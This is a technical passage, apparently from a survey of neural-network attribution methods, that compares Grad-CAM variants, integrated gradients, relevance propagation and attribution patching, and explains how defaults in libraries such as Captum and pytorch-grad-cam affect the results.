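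The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG-16. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the last convolutional layer, so saturation can affect it in these networks too. The correction makes no difference in networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets. In these, each channel's gradient is the same at every position of the last convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and class activation mapping agree there.

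Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without average pooling. The average overlap with human outlines of the objects was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet. They also showed pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class to 42 workers. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM maps bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. Grad-CAM therefore looked better and located objects better, although it is the less faithful method. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with an object should never be used to test an explanation, because a network may recognise a train by the tracks.

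In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the error on a network that could not see part of the image. They modified VGG-16 so that its first fully connected layer ignored the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer. The other five rows respond to large patches of the image, so only the bottom 24% was hidden from the network. The masked network reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% without the mask. They then made two sets of 100 images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden part.

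In the first set of images, each of which joined pieces of two photographs, the size of the Grad-CAM map inside the blind part was 22.7% of the whole map's size, compared with 0% for HiResCAM. Size here means the square root of the sum of a map's squared values. A second set, made of generated images, gave similar results. Grad-CAM therefore highlighted animals that could not have affected the prediction.

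HiResCAM made a different error. Its enlarged maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, including a large area that could affect the network's output. Its values are correct for the grid, but enlarging the grid treats each cell as if it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. The textbook identified this weakness, and no choice of weights removes it.

### Later variants

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues proposed *Grad-CAM++* (2018) because Grad-CAM can miss small objects, or some of several objects of the same kind. They imagine three feature maps of 80 cells, with 15, 4 and 2 active cells, where the gradient is 1 at active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patterns fade although each cell matters equally. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and gives each one its own coefficient, so that small patterns can count as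 much as large ones:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

Here $a_{ij}^{kc}$ is the coefficient.

The Grad-CAM++ paper tested the method by multiplying each image by its map and running the network on the result. On ImageNet, the network's confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. This test favours maps that cover more of the image, since a map equal to 1 everywhere would leave the confidence unchanged. In a study where 13 people chose the more convincing map for each of 250 images, Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM scored 56.08, and "same" scored 84.23.

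However, the coefficients seem to do very little in practice. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, rewrote the formula that most implementations use as

$$a_{ij}^{kc} = \frac{1}{2 + g_{ij}^{kc}\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}$$

where $g_{ij}^{kc}$ is the gradient of the logit. They ran VGG-16 on 10,000 images and found that the second term in the denominator is usually small, so nearly all the coefficients are close to ½. A constant coefficient cannot restore small patterns. In the example with 15, 4 and 2 active cells, it would leave the weights in the same ratio as Grad-CAM's.

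Lerma and Lucas also found mistakes in the derivation, which treats the coefficients as constants although they depend on the activations. The same reasoning applied to $ax = x^2$ would give $a = 2x$ instead of $a = x$. The coefficients can become very large when the denominator is close to zero, and the largest in their test was above 500,000. Lerma and Lucas attribute most of the improvement over Grad-CAM to using only positive gradients.

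XGrad-CAM, from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* by Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), keeps one weight per feature map but chooses it to satisfy axioms, including conservation. The weight is an average of the gradients in which stronger activations count more:

$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A feature map multiplied by its XGrad-CAM weight has the same sum as its activations multiplied elementwise by their gradients. With activations (1, 3) and gradients (3, −1), the weight is $(3 - 3)/4 = 0$. This matches the map's total effect, but the heatmap doesn't show the opposite effects of 3 and −3 at the two positions.

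LayerCAM, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), aims at finer maps than the last layer allows. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies each activation by its own gradient, but it first sets negative gradients to zero. The methods compare as follows on the same two places, before any final ReLU:

| Method | Weight at the two places | Map | Total (the true total is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1, 1 | (1, 3) | 4 |
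| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | 1.5, 1.5 | (1.5, 4.5) | 6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 3, −1 | (3, −3) | 0 |
| LayerCAM | 3, 0 | (3, 0) | 3 |

After a final ReLU, HiResCAM and LayerCAM give the same map here, but they can differ when there are several feature maps. If another feature map adds 4 at the second place, HiResCAM gives that place $4 - 3 = 1$ and LayerCAM gives it 4, because LayerCAM drops the $-3$, which is evidence against the class.

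None of the methods in the table solves saturation, because the map is zero wherever the gradients are zero. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) replaces the gradients with their averages along a path from a baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) applies integrated gradients to the feature maps without averaging over positions. This method also satisfies the dummy axiom, which Grad-CAM can violate. For example, if the output is $A_1$ and the activations are (1, 3), Grad-CAM gives the second position three times as much credit as the first, even though the second doesn't affect the output.

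*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) proposes a class activation method that adapts to each input. It notes that Smooth Grad-CAM++, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, can blur fine detail, and that XGrad-CAM still depends on reliable gradients in deep layers.

### Medical images

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) treats methods based on class activation mapping as one of the four main groups of visual explanation in its field. The weaknesses of these methods are more serious in medical images, because signs of disease are often small and a doctor may act on their location.

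Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. In their examples, the network had found two lung abnormalities. The HiResCAM maps highlighted the lungs, while the Grad-CAM maps suggested that the network had used the heart and chest wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject a sound prediction. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often Grad-CAM maps are misleading in this way.

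Coarse grids are a particular problem for diabetic retinopathy, where the lesions can be tiny. *VR-FuseNet* (2025) therefore explains its classifier of retinal photographs with LayerCAM, which combines detail from shallow layers with broader regions from deep layers. Finer maps are easier to compare with visible lesions, but a map that matches them well may still misrepresent what the network used.

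### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps in the usual sense. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer then uses attention to update every token with information from all the others. Many vision transformers add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and collects the information for the final prediction.

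To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, programmers usually treat each embedding dimension as a feature map, remove the class token, and arrange the patch tokens in their original grid. If only the class token feeds the classifier, the patch tokens after the last layer cannot affect the logit, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Programmers therefore use an earlier point in the network or weight the patch tokens by the gradient of the logit with respect to the class token.

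Some transformers avoid this difficulty by averaging all the patch tokens before the final linear layer. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that class activation mapping then works without changing or retraining the network. The two sums can be swapped as before, with patches in place of grid cells. The arithmetic is exact, but attention may already have moved information between patches, so a high value for a patch's token does not prove that the evidence was in that patch.

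Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, listed the choices that Grad-CAM leaves open in a transformer. A user can take the feature maps from six places in each layer, including the normalised tokens, the attention matrix and the output of the feed-forward network. The gradients can come from the class token or from an average over the patches, and the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) can be combined before or after the ReLU. Together with the choice of layer, these options give well over 100 plausible maps of the same image and class for one standard transformer. For a photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Intermediate layers often gave more convincing maps than the last one.

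In models that combine images and text, a map can show which patches support the match between an image and a whole caption, or only those connected with the word "dog". After cross-attention, where text tokens take in information from the image, the outputs belong to words rather than patches, so a user can't arrange them as a picture. The attention matrix between words and patches keeps the patch layout and can give a separate map for each word.

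Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. They found:

| How the paper supported its use of Grad-CAM | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justified an adaptation, or used one from earlier work | 26 |
| Cited an adaptation without saying that it used it | 18 |
| Cited only a software library | 17 |
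| Cited nothing | 13 |

The sample covers papers from a few open-access venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Most of the papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, but 23 built them into a method, where an unreported choice can change the results as well as the map. With more than 100 maps available, an author can pick the most convincing one, even unintentionally. Wall and colleagues ask authors to state the layer, the set of activations, the output whose gradient they took, the treatment of the class token and attention heads, and how they turned the tokens back into a grid, but they do not recommend a single correct adaptation.

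## Language models and hidden units

Integrated gradients needs an input that can change a little at a time, and text cannot. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between "good" and "excellent". But the model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these can change smoothly. A program therefore computes attributions for the embeddings and adds them up for each token. If token $t$ has the embedding $e_t$ and the baseline embedding $e'_t$, and $E$ and $E'$ stand for the embeddings of the whole text and the whole baseline, the token gets

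$$R_t = \sum_d (e_{t,d} - e'_{t,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(E' + \alpha(E - E')\big)}{\partial e_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1, 3), the baseline is zero, and the average gradients along the line are (0.5, 0.4, −0.1). The products are 1, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to a token score of 0.3. Completeness still holds for the token scores because summing in groups does not change the total. Many studies use a score that takes less computation, the gradient norm, which is the size of the gradient vector at the input, measured for instance by the sum of its absolute values. It is never negative, so it cannot show that a token counted against the answer.

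### Points that are not words

With a zero baseline, the midpoint of the path is the same text with every embedding scaled by one half. The model almost certainly has no tokens with those embeddings and saw nothing like them in training. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, suggest that the path can still make sense for a single word, because the line from zero to "excellent" may pass near "okay", "decent" and "good". Sanyal and Ren (2021) proposed a method that picks intermediate points close to the embeddings of real words and adjusts them so that no coordinate reverses direction. The attributions still add up to the change in the output, but they lose the properties that hold only for the straight-line path.

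Choosing a baseline raises the same difficulty. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page, lists the usual choices as the zero vector, the padding token that fills up short texts, the mask token and an average. Models like BERT learn by guessing words hidden behind a mask token, so for them that token stands for an unknown word. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work that found the mask token to be the best baseline for BERT, with little difference between padding and zero. Models that write text from left to right usually have no mask token. Ye and colleagues found that zero beat padding on all six tasks for one such model, Gemma-2-2B.

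Integrated gradients also attributes part of the output to tokens that don't represent any part of the input, such as the class token of a vision transformer. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, point out that this share is hard to pass on to the image patches because, in later layers, the class token already mixes information from all of them.

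### Finding the example that mattered

In-context learning is when a model works out a task from a few solved examples placed before the question in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025) uses integrated gradients to measure how much each example influenced the prediction. It reports that the scores captured this influence reliably and that later examples generally scored higher. Methods that do not use gradients had shown a consistent positional bias, so integrated gradients probably did not create the pattern. This agreement is weaker evidence that the score of any one example is right.

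Ye and colleagues tested that more directly, with prompts in which one example identifies the rule. If "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number of letters. If "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", the rule must be to add two. They placed one decisive example at a random position among ambiguous ones and checked whether each method ranked it first, or at least in the top two. They used six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and only questions that the models had answered correctly.

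Integrated gradients was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks, and the plain gradient norm tended to be the best. Ye and colleagues suspect that integrated gradients did poorly because a prompt partway along the path to the zero vector may no longer pose the same task, so its gradients would be a poor guide to the original one.

The comparison also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. The other methods explained why the model preferred the right answer to the answer under the rival rule, while integrated gradients explained only the probability of the right answer. It used a software library's default settings, although language models can need hundreds of integration steps.

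Removing examples one at a time did best overall, but it often missed the decisive example. In one task, Gemma-2-2B without that example answered 98% of the questions correctly when the true rule was its default, and 0.5% when it was the other rule. The model hardly needed the example in the first case, so a low attribution score for it may be correct.

The positional bias varies too. In Ye and colleagues' recall task, integrated gradients did better when the key example came last, while on another task the gradient norm and removal did better when it came first. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) found high gradient norms for both the first and last examples in prompts with 10 relevant examples and 40 distractors. In *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), attributions for a BERT classifier only slightly favoured the last of three sentences.

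Long prompts make the scores harder to use. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it, and measured how much of the total score fell on the instructions, the password sentence and the question. They did not test integrated gradients. For Mistral-7B the shares were:

| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
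| Same score for every token | 7.20% | 0.72% |
| Gradient norm | 10.22% | 1.17% |
| Gradient times input | 13.58% | 1.81% |
| AT2, a linear model built on attention | 20.43% | 5.59% |
| ABO, the method Zhang and colleagues propose | 45.34% | 15.43% |

ABO learns a small attention bonus for each token that makes the model's answer more likely, and uses the bonus as the token's score. The gradient methods did poorly at both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. Their results look much worse at 10,000, but the share that an equal split would give also falls tenfold, and relative to that share they did slightly better than at 1,000. On a long prompt, thousands of small errors add up to nearly the whole score.

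### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the layers, without using an integration path. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) adapted it to transformers in *AttnLRP*. An attention layer multiplies attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each of the others, by values, which contain the information drawn. Both depend on the input. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between weights and values, while an older variant, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values.

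The advantage is that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every step. *ICE* (2026), a comparison of explanation methods, left out integrated gradients for models with 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory. Running the steps one after another saves memory but takes longer.

The equal split has a flaw that You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, demonstrate with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first:

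| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

The equal split therefore violates implementation invariance, and integrated gradients does not. But on real text the ranking of the methods was the opposite. You and colleagues removed one token at a time from movie reviews, recorded how BERT's logit changed, and correlated the changes with each method's scores:

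| Method | Single sentences (SST) | Full reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients was also far behind both relevance methods when the researchers removed many tokens in order of their scores. Its performance may have suffered because they rescaled each text's scores to add up to 1, which reverses the sign of every score if the original total is negative. Even so, implementation invariance doesn't guarantee that the scores predict the effect of removing a word.

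According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early relevance methods for transformers passed no relevance through the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers. *Revisiting LRP* adds that existing versions ignore the encoding of each token's position, so they lose some relevance on the way back to the input.

### Conductance

The path integral can also score a unit inside the network. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, each hidden unit's activation $h$ changes as well. Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018, multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the unit by the unit's own rate of change:

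$$C_h = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{dh}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

If every path from the input to the output passes through a given layer, the chain rule implies that the conductances of that layer's units sum to $F(x) - F(x')$.

The straight line in the input usually becomes a curve in the hidden layer. Suppose one input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, two hidden units compute $x$ and $x^2$, and the output is their product. The units follow the curve $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, so their conductances are ⅓ and ⅔. A straight line between the layer's start and end activations would give ½ each. Lundstrom and colleagues credit a second 2018 paper with recognising conductance as a kind of path method. This makes conductance faster to compute, because a program needs only the gradient at the hidden layer and the change in each activation between steps.

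*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) adds up the conductance scores of all the units at each position in a text to see which positions matter at each layer. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) describes a related integral, integrated gap gradients, for finding neurons tied to social bias. Suppressing those neurons can reduce the bias without retraining the model.

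### Attribution patching

The most direct way to test a hidden component is to replace its activation. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". It then reruns the first prompt with one component's activation copied from the second, and records the change in a measure $L$, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is". Each component or connection tested needs its own run, and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between its components.

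Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. If $z$ is an activation on the original prompt and $z'$ its value on the other, the estimate is

$$(z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every component. This is gradient times input with a second prompt as the baseline, so saturation defeats it in the same way. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, for example, the gradient through its softmax almost vanishes.

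Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repair this by running the model on blends of the two prompts' embeddings and averaging the gradients. A single activation that falls from 2 to 0 shows the failure and the repair, with five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2):

| Measure $L(z)$ | True effect | Gradient at $z = 2$ | Average of the gradients at 0 and 2 | Average over five points |
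|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - z)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | −0.8 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1.5)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The second function is flat at both ends, so only the points in between reveal the effect.

Plain attribution patching can also give every component a score of zero. A common measure of a patch's effect is the divergence between the patched model's output probabilities and the original ones. On the original prompt, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every component.

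Hanna and colleagues tested the repair on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They used each method's scores to choose a small set of connections, called a circuit, and replaced the activations on all the others with those from the second prompt. A circuit was faithful if the model still behaved as before. The repaired method matched or beat the plain one on every task. When the task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, plain attribution patching produced no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 connections, because it missed a crucial connection between the embeddings and the first feed-forward block. When the task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the original behaviour, while real activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

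Five steps were enough, perhaps partly because the two prompts are much closer together than a photograph and a black image. The repair therefore takes about five times as long as the plain method. Averaging the gradients at just the two prompts did almost as well, and was clearly worse only on verb agreement. The repaired scores were better at picking out the few connections that mattered most, but they were not reliably closer to the true effects.

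*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation and still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The paper compares the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 using the gradient and 0.956 using the new coefficient. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. In a test on a smaller model, the circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found using integrated gradients with 10 steps. Unlike plain gradients, RelP requires the user to choose a propagation rule for each type of layer.

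### Attributions and the choice of axes

Pixels are natural units for attribution, but hidden units may not be, because rotating a layer's activations and building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Some researchers conclude that attributions inside a network should stay consistent under such changes of coordinates. In particular, if one axis points straight from the baseline activations to the actual ones, it should get all the credit, because nothing changes along the other axes.

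Only the straight-line path guarantees zero attribution to every direction whose value is the same at both ends. Suppose two units go from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the output is $(h_2^2 - h_1^2)/2$. We can rotate the axes so that one runs along the diagonal and the other across it. On the straight line, the activations never move across the diagonal, so the second axis gets zero attribution. On the curve $(t, t^2)$, they leave the diagonal and come back, and the second axis gets an attribution of ⅙, although its value is zero at both ends.

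Even with the straight line, the attributions depend on the axes. In this example, the original units get −½ and ½, while both rotated axes get zero. The argument also relies on the claim that the other axioms limit the choice to averages over monotone paths, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed needs an extra condition. The axes are also not always arbitrary, since a ReLU acts on each unit separately and rotating its inputs would change the result.

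Another objection is that, for a single prompt, the direction that receives all the attribution is always that of the activations themselves, so every prompt would produce its own "feature". Finding directions that the network reuses requires many prompts and a choice of how to combine their attributions. Supporters of the method use the root mean square, so that positive and negative attributions do not cancel. The result no longer satisfies completeness, and critics warn that any average can hide behaviour that appears in only a few cases.

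As with pixels, removing one component takes less compute than calculating an integral. But integrated gradients can be faster for scoring every pair of features in two neighbouring layers, because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the features in the lower layer.

The baseline is also a free choice for hidden units, and no option fits every layer. If each layer's baseline is its average activation over the data, passing one layer's baseline through the network generally does not produce the next layer's baseline, so the attributions do not add up consistently from layer to layer. A baseline of zero has the same problem with a sigmoid, which outputs ½ when its input is zero.

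## Software libraries and their defaults

Most people run attribution methods through a software library, which uses its defaults for any settings they leave out. Even the result of a one-line call to integrated gradients depends on a baseline, a number of steps and a method for combining three colour channels into one image.

### Which methods are easy to package

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad need only the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute automatically. A program can feed altered copies of the input to the network, collect the gradients and average them, without using any information about the network's layers. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* of Captum, Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, lists integrated gradients as suitable for any differentiable model. Captum's NoiseTunnel function adds SmoothGrad's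 noisy copies of the input to any other method in the library.

DeepLIFT is harder to implement in a library because the Rescale rule replaces the gradient at every nonlinearity, so the program has to find them all. Captum runs the input and the baseline through the network as one batch and attaches a hook to each nonlinear layer it recognises. The hook, which is code that runs whenever data passes through the layer, applies the Rescale rule in place of the ordinary gradient.

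Grad-CAM needs only gradients, but it needs them at a particular layer, and networks store their layers under different names. The user therefore has to name the layer. grad-cam's *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the documentation of the package also known as pytorch-grad-cam, lists common choices:

| Network | Suggested layer |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | `model.layer4[-1]` |
| VGG, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet | `model.features[-1]` |
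| Vision transformer | `model.blocks[-1].norm1` |

The layer a library suggests for Grad-CAM can differ from the one in the original paper. For PyTorch's VGG-16, the suggested layer is `features[-1]`, the max-pooling layer after the last convolution, so the map has 7 by 7 cells instead of 14 by 14. For vision transformers, the suggested point is just before the last attention step, and the user must also supply a function that turns the tokens back into a grid.

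### From research code to general libraries

The researchers who developed these methods released the first implementations. Selvaraju and colleagues released Grad-CAM code for Torch, PyTorch's predecessor. The DeepLIFT repository also included gradient times input, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and it now directs users with unsupported networks to other implementations. Google's PAIR group published the saliency package with SmoothGrad in 2017. For a time, the package averaged squared gradients by default.

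General libraries then offered several methods through one interface. Ancona's DeepExplain used the average-slope version of DeepLIFT in TensorFlow, and Captum's code cites the same formulation. Koenen and Wright date iNNvestigate, for Keras, to 2019 and Zennit, for PyTorch, to 2021. Their package, innsight, brought these methods to R. In 2019, tf-explain let users produce maps while a TensorFlow network was training, and Google Cloud began to offer integrated gradients as a hosted service.

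The SHAP library, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, has two functions for neural networks. DeepExplainer averages DeepLIFT scores over a set of background examples, and GradientExplainer does the same with gradients, as in expected gradients. Facebook, now Meta, released Captum in 2019.

SHAP, Captum and pytorch-grad-cam were all being maintained in 2026. SHAP 0.52.0 came out on 28 May, according to its release notes, and Anaconda, which distributes Python packages, updated its copy of Captum 0.9.0 on 20 May. Version 1.5.7 of pytorch-grad-cam includes a method from a paper published in May. Captum has dropped its visual interface, Captum Insights.

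### What happens when the user sets nothing

The functions differ most in their baselines and in whether they check completeness:

| Function | Baseline if the user gives none | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|
| Captum, integrated gradients | All zeros | Only on request |
| Captum, DeepLIFT | All zeros | Only on request |
| Captum, DeepLIFT with several baselines | None, the user must supply at least two | Only on request |
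| SHAP, DeepExplainer | None, the user must supply background data | On by default in PyTorch |
| tangermeme, DeepLIFT for DNA | 20 shuffled copies of the sequence | Warning if the gap exceeds 0.001 |

Captum's page on integrated gradients gives a default of 50 steps. Xplique, a TensorFlow library, has the same default, and both libraries use a baseline of zero by default. Alibi, another TensorFlow library, uses 50 steps in its documented example. Captum and Alibi place the points where they evaluate the gradient by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses the positions and weights so that the sum is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. For $x^3$ at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0, two such points give the correct attribution of 1, while the ordinary sum over 50 evenly spaced points gives 1.03.

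This advantage can disappear in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps. For $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 4$, the gradient drops from 1 to 0 a quarter of the way along the line. The correct attribution is again 1, but 50 Gauss-Legendre points give about 1.045 and 50 evenly spaced points give 0.96. The error can be much larger in real networks, as Swain and Singhi found on photographs, so 50 steps is a starting point that the user should check.

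The example in Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* makes that check look easier than it is. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give identical attributions for a small network, and the gaps are below one millionth. The two methods have to agree here because the network's first layer has no bias and the baseline is zero, which makes the gradient constant along the whole line. A network with biases before its ReLUs need not behave this way.

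Its SmoothGrad example is also a poor template. It uses 4 noisy copies and a noise standard deviation of 0.02 for inputs between 0 and 1, compared with 50 copies and 10–20% of the input range in the original paper. The standard deviation is in the units of the input, so it has to change with the preprocessing. After the usual ImageNet normalization, 10–20% of the range is about 0.45 to 0.9.

Captum has no setting for choosing between logits and probabilities. It explains whatever the network returns, which is a logit if the network ends in a linear layer and a probability if it ends in a softmax. The user also has to choose the class. The pytorch-grad-cam example uses class 281, "tabby cat" in ImageNet, so anyone who copies that line and loads a photograph of a dog gets a map for "tabby cat", with no error message.

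### Layers that DeepLIFT code misses

Captum's DeepLIFT supports only the Rescale rule. It attaches hooks to eight activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and GELU, and to max-pooling and softmax layers. A nonlinear operation without a hook keeps its ordinary gradient, so the attributions may no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how convincing the wrong result can look. The tutorial explains a network that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The score it explains comes from a custom layer that multiplies each logit by its softmax probability, and neither tangermeme nor Captum recognised that layer as nonlinear. Across 20 baselines, the attributions missed the correct total by 0.66 to 1.40, yet the map still highlighted the GATA motif.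 When the tutorial inserted a weaker version of the motif, the faulty map highlighted that too, but the motif disappeared once the layer had the right rule. The network's prediction for the weak motif showed hardly any binding, which supports the corrected map. tangermeme printed a warning and Captum did not.

The tutorial suggests that gaps regularly above 0.01 mean a missed layer, while rounding errors usually stay below 0.001. In its example, rounding errors were around $10^{-7}$ on a CPU and $10^{-5}$ on a GPU. These thresholds are absolute, so they suit outputs of roughly the same size as the tutorial's.

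The check can also fail when the attributions are right. People who work with DNA often give Captum an extra function that adjusts the scores for the four possible letters. Captum measures the gap after applying that function, and in the tutorial the gaps for correct attributions were 2.3 to 3.8.

Captum's 2026 source code has rules for many more operations, including products, matrix multiplication and functions that the network calls directly instead of through a layer. These rules cover the product and the softmax in the GATA2 example, so newer versions may handle it. The new rule for products also restores completeness in the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Captum's *FAQ* still tells users to define every activation as a layer, which remains safer, especially with an older release.

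Reused layers cause a different failure. Many networks call one ReLU layer several times, as PyTorch's standard ResNets do within each block. Captum stores each layer's inputs and outputs, so the second call overwrites the values from the first. During the backward pass, the code uses the stored values once and deletes them, then stops with an error when it reaches the earlier call. Giving each call its own ReLU fixes this without changing the function the network computes, because a ReLU has no weights.

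PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers are harder to handle because hooks cannot reach the tanh and sigmoid functions inside them. Updating Captum can also change the results. A GitHub bug report describes a change between versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0 that made part of the DeepLIFT code use only a slice of the gradient.

### A zero baseline is usually grey

Image networks rarely receive raw pixel values. The usual ImageNet preprocessing scales each colour to between 0 and 1, subtracts an average (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue) and divides by a standard deviation (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). An input of zero then represents the average colour, a slightly warm grey with RGB values of about 124, 116 and 104 out of 255, and black becomes −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80.

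Captum's default baseline is zero, which is grey rather than black when the images have been normalized by subtracting each channel's mean. A user who accepts the default and describes the baseline as black misreports the comparison, because pixels of that grey get no credit while black pixels can get a lot. Captum also accepts a different single number as the baseline, but no single number represents black in all three channels. A black baseline requires a whole image, made by sending a black picture through the same preprocessing as the photograph. If the network does its own normalization in its first layer, zero does represent black.

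### From numbers to colours

Integrated gradients returns three attributions per pixel of a color image, one per channel, which must be combined into one value to draw a heatmap. Xplique can take their sum, mean, minimum or maximum, but only the sum preserves completeness. The choice can also change how pixels rank. If one pixel has attributions of 2, −2 and 0 and another has 1 in every channel, the sum ranks the second pixel higher, 3 to 0, but the maximum ranks the first higher, 2 to 1.

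The colour scale can change the impression just as much. Five pixels with attributions of 40, 4, 2, 0 and −4 could appear as follows, where 1 is the strongest colour:

| Treatment | 40 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the largest absolute value | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Limit values to between −4 and 4, then divide by 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| The same, then take absolute values | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
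| Stretch from lowest to highest | 1 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0 |

Without a limit on the colour scale, one pixel with an extreme value seems to explain everything. Taking absolute values makes evidence against the class look like evidence for it. Stretching the values so that the lowest has no colour and the highest has full colour gives some colour to pixels with no attribution and none to the pixel that counts most strongly against the class. For signed attributions, a scale centred on zero with a different colour on each side avoids the last two errors, but the caption still needs to state any limit.

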